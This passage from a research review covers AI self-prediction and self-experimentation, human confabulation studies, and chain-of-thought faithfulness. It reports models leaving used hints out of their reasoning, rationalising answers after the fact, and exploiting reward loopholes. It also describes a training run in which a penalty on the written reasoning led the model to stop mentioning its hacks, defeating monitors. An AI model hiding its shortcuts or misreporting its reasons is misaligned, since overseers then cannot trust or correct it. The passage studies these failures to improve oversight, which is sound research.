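Training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction â or by changing the activations a so that they are easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect to make the networks simpler. They measured simplicity by the spread of the weights in the final layer and by the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of the network's effective number of parameters. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that predicted activations, so that all the networks had the same structure.

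Both measures fell on all three tasks, which were recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and judging whether film reviews were positive. The effective number of parameters generally fell further when self-prediction had more weight. Accuracy changed little on the images and rose slightly on the reviews. But a high weight on self-prediction prevented the two smallest digit networks from learning the main task properly.

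The networks became simpler because the training loss changed the activations they were predicting. Like the messages of an ordinary decoder, the predictions were not used by any other part of the network, so removing them left the classifier's answers unchanged.

It is also unclear how much the effect depends on self-prediction. Commenting on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers' post about the work, a reader pointed out that a network could always predict zero and learn to keep its activations small. The extra loss would then be ‖a‖², an ordinary penalty on large activations. The researchers agreed that they should compare self-prediction with such a penalty but had not yet done so. The narrower spread of weights in the final layer doesn't show whether self-prediction matters, because smaller activations require larger final weights to produce the same outputs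 but also slow the growth of those weights during training.

Another worry is that the network could copy its activations to the output. Copying corresponds to W = I, where W is the weight matrix that computes the predictions and I is the identity matrix. The researchers reply that W − I did not approach zero in training, but this does not rule out copying. If two activations always have the same value, the network can predict each one by copying the other, which gives perfect predictions even though W is not the identity.

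Premakumar and colleagues also propose that networks trained this way should be easier for other agents to predict, which could help them cooperate. The classifiers in their experiments had no other agents to work with, so the experiments do not test this proposal. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses related work on groups of networks, some of which learned to predict the state of their own attention. On one interpretation, this also made them better at predicting the attention of others.

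### Networks that predict the effects of damage

A system can also predict how a change to itself would affect its output. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) proposes self-interventional learning, in which the system switches off some of its components, measures how much its output changes, and uses the results to predict the effects of changes it has not tried.

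The main tests used artificial networks with 24 components whose roles Tomaszewski had chosen but hidden from the learning procedure. Some pairs were redundant, so that either component could do the work alone. Others were complementary, so that both had to be active. If C(i) is the change in output after switching off component i, the interaction between two components is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

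Suppose a function contributes 0.3 to the output by this measure. If two redundant components perform it, switching off either one alone has no effect, so testing them one at a time can't reveal that the pair matters. Switching off both has an effect of 0.3, so J = 0.3. If the components are complementary, switching off either one or both has an effect of 0.3, so J = −0.3.

The average prediction error on untried pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of pairs tried rose from 4 to 56. In a separate experiment with 56 pairs, scrambling which result belonged to which pair raised the error to 0.0740, so the improvement depended on learning the effects of particular changes. The method recovered the sign of J for 96.7% of redundant pairs (58 of 60) but only 18.3% of complementary ones.

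Tomaszewski then tested the difference between having a self-model and using it. The system had to switch off whichever of six pairs would affect its output least. Regret was 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst. Average regret was 0.383 when the system chose at random and 0.261 when it chose the pair with the smallest predicted effect. Both conditions had the same self-model, so the improvement must have come from using it.

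A much simpler rule did almost as well. For each pair of components, it added the measured effects of switching off each one alone, then chose the pair with the smallest sum.

| Type of choice | Regret with the self-model | Regret with the simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Complementary pairs | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| Other pairs | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| All | 0.261 | 0.286 |

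The overall difference between the two was not statistically significant. The self-model was much better where redundancy mattered and much worse on ordinary pairs, for which simple addition is nearly perfect. Results on image classifiers were also mixed. On pictures of clothing, predicting which repairs would protect a network from damage led to better choices than testing the candidates directly, but on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

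The title somewhat overstates the extent to which the networks experiment on themselves. In the artificial tests, the self-model was a separate predictor built from decision trees, and a fixed rule turned its predictions into choices. The network did not have to learn to use the predictions, unlike the agent in the duck task, which had to learn to use its messages. Tomaszewski uses "self-knowledge" to mean only the ability to predict the effects of such changes, and does not claim that the network has privileged access to its own workings.

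## Hidden hints and unmentioned causes: when stated reasons are rationalisations

People's reports about themselves can fail much like those of an agent that ignores its own messages. A person may give a sensible reason for a choice that had a different cause. Psychologists test for this by secretly controlling the cause, asking for an explanation and checking whether it matches the cause. Researchers have since adapted this method to language models.

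### People who explain a choice wrongly

In the best-known case, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by about four to one, according to the blog post *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

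The stocking study shows that the explanations were wrong for the group, but it doesn't show which individuals were wrong, because some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. The direction of the effect also varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists many experiments in which people favoured the middle option instead, with items such as highlighter pens and chewing gum.

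*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study asked people what caused their decision, which differs from asking them to observe themselves deciding. The objection is good because a shopper may correctly report that she chose a pair because it felt softer, without knowing that its position made it feel softer. Her reason would then be a real step toward the choice, and her mistake would be leaving out the earlier cause.

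Nisbett and Wilson drew on many other experiments. In one, people received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. Those given a weak reason for repeating it learned faster the second time and showed smaller skin responses to the shocks than those given a good one, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt free to refuse moved towards the position they had defended, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

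Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot directly observe the process behind their judgements and instead infer an explanation from general beliefs about causes. Their explanations therefore tend to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is not. This makes a correct explanation weak evidence that a person has observed the cause. Tests are useful when the real cause differs from the plausible one.

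### Explanations for choices that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test single choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

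Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they mentioned afterwards are included. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some explanations given after a swap mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they could not have described the original choice. Others clearly described the face originally chosen, such as praise for a smile when the face on the card was solemn.

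Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. They mention the radical interpretation that people also invent their explanations for ordinary choices. The similar ratings do not establish this, because true and invented explanations can be equally confident and detailed.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025), a recent replication, disputes that people fail to notice the swaps. The experiment gave 41 participants eight swaps each, using colour photographs on a computer. Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps during the experiment. After learning about the manipulation, they picked out 84.5% of the swapped pairs, averaging fewer than one false alarm each. Of the ten participants who had never objected, nine explained that they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment, and eight said that they had given reasons for choosing the substituted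 picture.

The later answers are not conclusive, because someone who remembers her original choice can identify a swap afterwards even if she missed it at the time. But Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. On average, they widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when the participant raised no objection. Pupil size distinguished swapped from ordinary trials with 65.5% accuracy, but it could not distinguish reported swaps from unreported ones (51.4%). Pupil size worked rather like a probe, picking up information that the person had but did not state.

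The replication shows that a participant's failure to mention a swap is poor evidence that they missed it. Some people give reasons for a choice they know they did not make, because they think the situation calls for it. These results do not prove that participants in the 2005 study also noticed the swaps. Those participants saw a convincing card trick, whereas Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand and showed each picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation.

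### The speaking half of a divided brain

Experiments on split-brain patients are less open to this doubt. Surgeons treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half then receives only what appears on the opposite side of the patient's view, and usually only the left half can speak. An experimenter can therefore show an instruction or a picture to the half that cannot speak and ask the other half to explain the patient's response.

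Gazzaniga and LeDoux described the classic case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken. His left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

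Here the experimenters knew the real cause of the choice and knew that the speaking half of the patient's brain had not seen it. The patient combined what he could see, a claw and a shovel, into a plausible story, and showed no sign that he was guessing. The evidence comes from very few people with unusual brains, so it doesn't show how often other people do the same.

In all these cases, a person can produce the explanation from the situation, the choice and common sense. An observer with the same information could do the same, so the explanation isn't evidence of privileged access, meaning the ability to report on one's own states in a way an outsider can't.

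### Adding a hint and reading the reasoning

Researchers apply the same idea to language models by asking a question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the fraction of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of those 200, a disclosure rate of 25%. But models often answer differently when asked the same question twice. If 20 of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, the hint caused only 180, and the disclosure rate among those could be as high as 50/180, or 28%.

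Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave a model worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers checked 426 of these arguments, and only one mentioned the cue.

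In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler, and recorded whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. On some, the model nearly always gave the same answer whether or not it had finished its reasoning, so the rest of the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

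In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six types of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, an answer visible in the code that would grade the response, and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

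*Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, and scored their reasoning once with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge and once with an automated pipeline.

| Type of hint | Disclosure according to Sonnet | Disclosure according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy (a suggested answer) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
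| Grading code | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethically obtained information | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sonnet's ratings give an overall disclosure rate of about 70% across the five types of hint. This is much higher than the 2025 rates, but the models and the scoring both differ, so the comparison does not show that disclosure has improved. Changing only the judge moves the rate for suggested answers from second-lowest to highest. This is probably because the reasoning often repeats a user's suggestion without any statement that it affected the answer, which one judge may count as disclosure and the other may not.

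The averages also hide large differences between models. According to Sonnet, Step-3.5-Flash disclosed consistency hints only 13.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 16.7%, while Qwen3.5-27B disclosed suggested answers 24.2% of the time. Disclosure was lowest for the two hints that apply social pressure and highest for the two that involve breaking rules. *Lie to Me* had predicted a different order, with subtle hints disclosed less often than obvious ones.

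*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted cues directly into a model's reasoning, checked whether the answer changed, and then asked the model to explain its answer. The insertions reliably changed the answers, although DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the more plausible ones. The explanations seldom mentioned the insertions, and most models almost never disclosed the blatantly unsuitable ones. Qwen3-235B disclosed 17.9% of the unsuitable insertions and a much higher share of the plausible ones.

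The model's reasoning before the answer is easy to confuse with its explanation afterwards. The reasoning influenced the answer, so it meets at least part of the definition of use. The explanation was newly generated and left out that influence. A user who asks a model why it gave an answer may therefore get a worse account than one who reads the reasoning.

### Omitted causes and false causes

An explanation is incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer, but the reasons it does give may still be genuine. Suppose a model chooses option B whenever its total support for B reaches 1, and this support comes partly from its written reasons and partly from a hint. The table shows three models that all write the same explanation and never mention the hint.

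| Model | Support from reasons | Support from hint | Answer | Answer without the hint | Answer with the reasons replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.6 | B | not B | not B |
| Q | 0 | 1.2 | B | not B | B |
| R | 1.2 | 1.2 | B | B | B |

Model P's answer depends on both the hint and its stated reasons, so its explanation is true but omits a cause. Model Q's stated reasons don't affect its answer, so its explanation is a rationalisation. A standard hint test can't distinguish the two, because both switch to B when the hint appears and neither mentions it. Replacing the stated reasons can, because this changes P's answer but not Q's.

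The test excludes model R because R answers B with or without the hint. But the hint would be enough to make R choose B even if R's reasons were bad. A disclosure rate doesn't cover models like R, since it includes only cases in which the hint changed the answer.

A hint can also influence the answer by changing the reasons. A model that reads a user's suggestion may look for arguments that support it, find some and then follow them. In that case, replacing the arguments would change the answer, so the model does use its written reasons. They mislead the reader only about why the model found those arguments and not others. The same may be true of the shopper who found one pair of stockings softer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that part of a hint's influence often passed through the reasoning, which is consistent with this account.

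In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) count omitted reasons separately from invented ones. In one of their examples, the user urges the model to choose A because everyone else has. The model works through the problem and chooses A without mentioning the pressure, which they call withholding an influencing factor. In another, the model concludes in its private reasoning that its result matches none of the options, but presents A to the user as the result of a calculation. This post-hoc rationalisation is worse because the reply gives a reason that the model's own reasoning contradicts.

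Yang and colleagues also found that telling models to skip their reasoning or keep it within a length limit increased these inconsistencies. This is some evidence that models leave out more of what affects their answers when they have less room to write. All the models they tested showed these inconsistencies, though larger models were generally more consistent.

### How training produces rationalisations

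No one needs to train a model to deceive for it to rationalise. Ordinary training can lead to it in at least four ways.

One source of rationalisation is imitation. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, including people's explanations of their own choices. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, many of these explanations name a plausible cause instead of the real one. Suppose that, of 100 shoppers explaining why they chose the right-hand stockings, 60 mention softness, 40 mention the weave and none mention position. A model that learns to predict these explanations will talk about softness and weave even if the order of the options strongly affects its own choices, because the loss does not compare the explanation with what happened inside the model.

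Trainers can also supply the wrong labels. The explanations they train a model to give often describe how they think the decision ought to be made. If a model that screens loan applications relies on postcodes and the labels all cite income, it will learn to cite income. In the duck task, labels that gave the ducks' true locations did little harm because the agent usually went where the ducks were. If it had often gone elsewhere, the same labels would have trained it to report the ducks' locations correctly while misreporting what it was acting on.

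A third source of rationalisation is an answer already fixed in the model's activations before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning that follows will most likely argue for that answer, because training text seldom contains an argument followed by an unrelated conclusion. This explains why Lanham and colleagues could cut the reasoning short on some tasks without changing the model's answer.

Finally, training may reward explanations for sounding good. Suppose a judge who sees only the text gives 0.9 to a neat derivation and 0.3 to an admission that the model followed a hint. If the model admits the hint with probability p, its average reward is 0.9 − 0.6p, which is highest when p = 0. This reward doesn't depend on what caused the answer, so training removes the admissions whether or not they are correct.

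Rewarding only the final answer avoids this pressure but does not ensure disclosure. Chen and colleagues found that such training at first made Claude 3.7 Sonnet mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. They also trained models in six environments that each contained a loophole for earning reward. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Training did not penalise mentioning the loophole, but the models could earn the reward without doing so.

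### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, so training punished the model for mentioning such shortcuts.

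To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run, described in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon's own training. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

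The 61% fall in hacking-related words is larger than the likely fall in the number of hacks that the model discussed openly. As a rough guide, if the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model must therefore have used fewer hacking-related words in other ways too, for example by discussing each hack more briefly. Anyone who monitored training by counting these words would have seen a large improvement while hacking was probably increasing.

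A small calculation shows why the penalty has this effect. Suppose a hack earns 1 point, and the grader subtracts 0.8 points if it detects the hack. It detects 90% of hacks that are mentioned in the reasoning and 30% of those that are not. An honest attempt succeeds half the time.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Hack and mention it | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 |
| Honest attempt | 0.50 |
| Hack without mentioning it | 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 |

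The penalty makes open hacking earn less reward than honesty, but silent hacking still earns more than either. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, it detects the same share of hacks whether or not the model mentions them there, so the model gains nothing by staying silent.

Google made roughly this comparison. In a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it comes from only two runs. Other models may respond more or less strongly to such a penalty. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which may make it easier for them to learn to leave things out.

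At the start of the small run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks, a much higher share than in Chen and colleagues' loophole environments. So written reasoning can be informative without special training, and training can make it less informative. For this reason, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Reasons that guide later choices

So far, a rationalisation has counted as a failure because it did not produce the decision it explains. But it may still affect the next decision. A person who wrongly attributes a donation to her concern for animals may give to an animal charity the following week because she gave that explanation.

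Cushman (2020) defends a version of this idea in *Rationalization is Rational*. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which often contain useful information that conscious reasoning cannot access. When people invent beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they can reason with some of that information. For instance, a cook who throws away a certain mushroom out of habit may explain that it is bad for the stomach. This explanation is false because the cook picked up the habit by copying a parent. But the belief about the mushroom may be true, and the cook can now use it to warn a guest or judge a similar mushroom.

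This depends on the habit being a good one. If the parent was just superstitious, the cook has acquired a false belief and a reason to spread it. Quilty-Dunn (2020) argues in *Rationalization is Irrational and Self-serving, but Useful*, a reply to Cushman, that people rationalise to protect a good opinion of themselves, which does not favour true beliefs. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) suggest in *Rationalization May Improve Predictability Rather Than Accuracy* that the main benefit of rationalisation is social. People who act on the reasons they give are easier to predict, which makes them better partners even when those reasons are inaccurate.

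The philosopher Victoria McGeer had already made this social role central in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007). On her view, people who say they want or believe something are partly making a commitment. Others will hold them to it, and they will adjust their behaviour to meet it. Self-descriptions can therefore become accurate because people regulate themselves to fit them, as well as because they observed themselves well.

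Choice blindness experiments give some evidence that false reports have lasting effects. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that people in earlier studies came to prefer the option that the experimenter had falsely presented as their choice. This does not show that the reasons people gave mattered, since believing they had chosen that option might be enough to change their preference.

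Strandberg and colleagues separated the effect of accepting a false answer from the effect of giving reasons for it in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They secretly reversed some of the answers that people had given to political questions. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also had to argue for them. A week later, both groups' opinions had moved towards the altered answers, but the group that argued for them had moved considerably further. Stating reasons therefore seems to have an effect of its own, although people who argue for a view also spend longer thinking about it, which may explain some of the difference.

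A language model can show a short-term version of the same effect. Its earlier explanations stay in the conversation and can affect its later answers, much as the inserted reasoning did in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. To test this, a researcher could let the model answer and explain itself, swap in a different explanation, and then ask a related question. If the new answer follows the replacement, the model uses its stated explanations in later decisions, whether or not the original explanation influenced its first answer.

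The effect would normally end with the conversation, because ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The model also lacks the social pressure that McGeer describes, since contradicting its last explanation has no consequences for it unless training supplies them.

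## Training written reasoning to match internal computation

The hint experiments compare a model's reasoning with a cause the experimenter planted. Researchers can also compare the reasoning with what a probe detects in the model's activations, and then train the model until the two agree. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did both in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. Such training can succeed either by teaching the model to describe its computation correctly or by making it compute its answers in the way it already describes.

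### Measuring agreement with a probe

For each task, Hong and colleagues picked one strategy, such as relying on a hint, and gave every response two yes-or-no labels. One label recorded whether the written reasoning showed the strategy, and the other recorded whether a linear probe detected it in the activations. They treated the probe's label as the truth and measured how well the written reasoning predicted it.

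Their score is a macro F1, the average of one F1 value for "used the strategy" and one for "did not use it". Each value is

F1 = 2a/(2a + d),

where a is the share of responses to which both labels give that value, and d is the share on which the labels disagree. For example, Qwen3-8B gave these results on questions with a hint:

| | Reasoning mentions the hint | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
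| Probe detects influence | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Probe detects no influence | 9.0% | 77.2% |

The labels disagree on 19.1% of responses. F1 is 7.4/26.5 = 0.28 for "used the hint" and 154.4/173.5 = 0.89 for "did not use it", so the macro F1, their average, is 0.59. This is only slightly better than chance. Hints seldom influenced this model and its reasoning seldom mentioned them, so even if mentions were unrelated to influence, the labels would agree on about 77% of responses, compared with the actual 80.9%, and the macro F1 would be about 0.50.

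### Three tasks

The first task used two-hop questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's husband?", which require combining two facts. The model was told to name the linking person, here Justin Bieber, before answering. The probe tested for this link in the activations at the last token of "Hailey Bieber", both in the question and in the first step of the reasoning.

For the hint task, the multiple-choice questions included a hint that suggested a wrong option. The researchers trained the probe to detect when the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. Another language model judged whether the reasoning showed awareness of the hint.

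In the multiplication task, the model had to use long multiplication on two-digit numbers. For 39 × 44, it should write the partial products 156 and 1560 and add them to get 1716. Hong and colleagues changed one partial product to test whether a model adds the numbers it has written. If 156 becomes 161, a model that adds will write 1721, while a model that recalls the answer will still write 1716. They trained the probe on the results of this test. They labeled the written reasoning positive if the partial products added up to the written answer.

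Across the three tasks, Llama3.1-8B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B scored between 0.448 (Gemma on two-hop questions) and 0.759 (Gemma on multiplication). Higher accuracy did not always come with better agreement. On multiplication, Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B (80.5% against 76.3%), but its answer reflected a changed partial product less often (45.6% against 66.3%).

The mismatches differed between tasks. When a hint determined Llama's and Gemma's answers, their reasoning mentioned it only 23% to 29% of the time. On multiplication, Qwen and Gemma often wrote correct steps but recalled the answer instead of using them. Llama more often used its partial products but added them wrongly. These addition errors count as mismatches, although a model that makes one has not misreported its method.

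On two-hop questions, the most common mismatch was an intermediate answer that the model named but the probe did not find. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model reached the final answer by a shortcut. The evidence for this is weak, because a model that writes "Justin Bieber" must have had the name in its activations just before writing it. The probe failed to find the name only at the last token of "Hailey Bieber", and the model may have worked it out a few tokens later and then used it.

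### Training for agreement

Hong and colleagues compared three training methods, each starting with 16 responses from the model to every training question:

- Rejection sampling keeps the responses whose two labels agree and trains the model to imitate them.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs the three responses with the highest reward with the three with the lowest, and trains the model to prefer the better one in each pair.
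- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that makes responses more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

The reward for DPO and GRPO was one point for a correct answer and one for agreement between the labels.

| Task | Score before training | Score after the best method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | 0.448–0.511 | 0.587–0.712 | Rejection sampling |
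| Hints | 0.574–0.595 | 0.689–0.729 | DPO |
| Multiplication | 0.587–0.759 | 0.678–0.870 | Rejection sampling for Llama, DPO for the others |

GRPO usually helped less, and it lowered Llama's score on multiplication by 0.066. No method reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points on the first two tasks, and all of them raised it on multiplication. The full reward combined correctness and agreement. Rewarding only correct answers left agreement near or below its starting level, while rewarding only agreement reduced accuracy on two-hop questions and hints.

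Training on two-hop questions also raised the hint score, by 0.09 to 0.17, and training on hints raised the two-hop score by 0.09 to 0.10. Neither kind of training changed the multiplication score by more than 0.04, and training on multiplication raised the other two scores by at most 0.03. The model apparently learned something from the two-hop and hint tasks that did not apply to multiplication.

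### A changed report or a changed computation

The reward depends only on whether the two labels match, so a change in either label can increase it. To find out what had changed, Hong and colleagues selected the test cases that had moved towards agreement during training. They intervened on these cases in the models from before and after training and counted how often the output changed.

| Task | Intervention | Output changed, before training | Output changed, after training |
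|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Replace the written partial products with wrong ones | 29.0% | 72.0% |
| Two-hop questions | Replace the link's activation with that of another link | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Hints | Remove the hint | 59.5% | 62.7% |

In multiplication, the answer came to depend much more on the written steps, which Hong and colleagues describe as the model changing how it reasons. On the other two tasks, the effect of the intervention hardly changed, so they conclude that the model changed how it reports. This would also explain the pattern of transfer, since a habit of accurate reporting might carry over from hints to two-hop questions but would not teach a model to add.

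The difference probably comes from the tasks. The multiplication instructions fixed the form of the written steps, which left the model little room to describe its method differently. Following the steps also helped it get the right answer, and accuracy rose even when the researchers rewarded only agreement. But in the hint task, the model could mention the hint or leave it out without changing its answer.

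In Qwen3-8B, the largest change on the hint task was that the model stopped mentioning hints that had not influenced it, which happened on 8.2% of the questions. The judge counted any sign of awareness of the hint as a mention, even a sentence telling the user that the suggested answer was wrong. Such a sentence is true and useful, but in the score it counts as a false claim to have used the hint. Training could therefore raise the model's score without making its reports more informative, by teaching it not to discuss hints that it had considered and rejected.

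Longer reasoning makes this problem more visible. When Qwen3-8B wrote out a long chain of thought before answering, its score on the hint task fell from 0.586 to 0.352. The reasoning discussed the hint in about two thirds of responses, including many in which the probe detected no influence. When the hint did drive the answer, the full output mentioned it more than 90% of the time, while the final answer alone did so 24% to 41% of the time, so the low score came mostly from open discussion of the hint. Training in this mode raised the score by at most 0.05.

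The largest change on two-hop questions was that Qwen3-8B stopped naming a link that the probe could not find, which happened on 21.0% of them. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that the model no longer claimed steps it had not performed. But their rules also count the labels as agreeing when the model names a wrong link that the probe detects, so in some of these improvements the model may have named a wrong link that matched its activations.

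Rewarding agreement between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation can also change the model's answer. In one of the paper's examples, a hint suggested option D, and Llama answered C, the correct option, without mentioning the hint. After training, it mentioned the hint and repeated the argument for C, but chose D. Its report now matched its behaviour, but its answer was wrong.

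### Selected cases and imperfect probes

The rise from 29% to 72% comes from cases that the researchers selected because their labels had changed, and this kind of selection can exaggerate an effect. Suppose training has no effect, and a model follows a changed partial product on a random half of its attempts. If researchers select the problems where it ignored the change before training and followed it afterwards, they will still see a rise from 0% to 100%. The bias in the actual experiment should be smaller, because the researchers selected cases by the probe's labels, which only partly match the results of changing the numbers.

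The selected cases help answer the narrower question of whether training merely taught the model to produce activations that satisfy the probe. If it had, changing the partial products would still have had little effect on the answers. A rise of 43 percentage points is good evidence that at least some of the new labels were right.

It is a poor guide to the model's overall behaviour, though. The whole test set showed the same pattern, but with smaller changes. Qwen3-8B switched from recalling the answer to using the written steps on 7.6% of the multiplication problems. If the effect of changing the numbers rose by 43 points on those problems and stayed the same on all others, it would rise by only about 3 points overall. The measure also counts any change in the output, even if the new answer is not the sum of the new partial products, as it should be if the model uses them.

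The probes were right on 83% to 91% of new cases, which limits the score a perfectly accurate report could get. If half of a model's answers use the strategy and the probe is right 87% of the time in both halves, perfect reports score 0.87. Gemma's 0.870 on multiplication may therefore be close to the maximum. A model could also raise its score by learning to match the probe's mistakes.

In one of two checks, Hong and colleagues found that the multiplication probe detected more than whether the model's answer was correct. Qwen's average probe score was higher when it used its steps and got the answer wrong (0.585) than when it recalled the right answer (0.340). Gemma's scores differed in the same direction, but by less (0.595 against 0.496).

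In the other check, they measured agreement again with different tools, and scores still rose after training. For multiplication, they measured how much the model attended to its partial products while writing the sum. This measure gave the same label as the test with changed numbers in only 65% to 78% of cases. For hints, the tools agreed in 93% to 96% of cases, but the second tool was almost the same as the test used to train the probe. The multiplication check is more independent, but it also shows how uncertain the labels for single problems are.

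### Training the activations behind an explanation

Hong and colleagues rewarded the text for matching the activations. Ananthula and Kumarappan, as mentioned earlier, instead trained the activations to match an external checker's verdict. Their models wrote an explanation, called a rationale, followed by a short claim, such as whether a proof is valid. The loss was

L = L_text + λ₁·L_claim + λ₂·L_verdict.

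L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and L_claim trains the claim to be correct. For L_verdict, the researchers averaged the activations over the rationale and trained a linear classifier jointly with the model to predict the verdict from this average.

In the small artificial task, each example had one of eight states, and the model always claimed the right one after the rationale, with or without L_verdict. The difference appeared only in the patching test described earlier, where the claim followed activations copied into the rationale in 73% to 89% of cases with L_verdict and 31% without it. As in the toy network with two weights, models with identical answers depended on their explanations to very different degrees. Each percentage comes from only 64 pairs of examples and a model with two layers. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it may not hold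 in larger models.

This training does not ensure that the model's written explanations are correct, and in the code task they described unrelated algorithms. The model had to explain a short program and make claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the length of the input. The 98.6% coupling mentioned earlier is the share of correct claims that the classifier recovered from the explanation's activations, compared with 28.6% without L_verdict. But given a program that sorts a list, the model wrote in its explanation that the program adds up the numbers in a list, and gave the wrong running time. Its separate claims about the same program were correct.

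L_verdict does not depend on which words the model writes. Once the classifier can predict the verdict, the loss is close to zero, even if the explanation is poor. Increasing λ₂ from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the text. A pretrained model did no better than one trained from scratch, so a lack of language ability did not cause the failure.

The experiment's design partly caused this failure, however. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on programs paired with explanations of other programs, so minimizing L_text itself meant learning to write unrelated prose. The result shows that training the activations does not correct bad explanations, but not that the same training would produce unrelated prose if the explanations in the training data were accurate.

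### An attention mask and the channel it leaves open

Ananthula and Kumarappan also designed an attention mask that prevents the claim from drawing directly on the input. They developed it for the board game Go, and it divides the text into three blocks called board, explanation and claim. Tokens in the explanation can attend to the board and to earlier parts of the explanation. Tokens in the claim can attend only to the explanation. Information about the board can therefore reach the claim only through the explanation's activations.

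As with Wang and colleagues' attention block, leakage is still possible because those activations can hold information that the words do not express. In a version of the code task with a similar mask, the classifier recovered every claim from the explanation's activations. When the researchers gave it only the model's probabilities for each possible word, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. Much of the information was evidently in the activations rather than in the model's choice of words.

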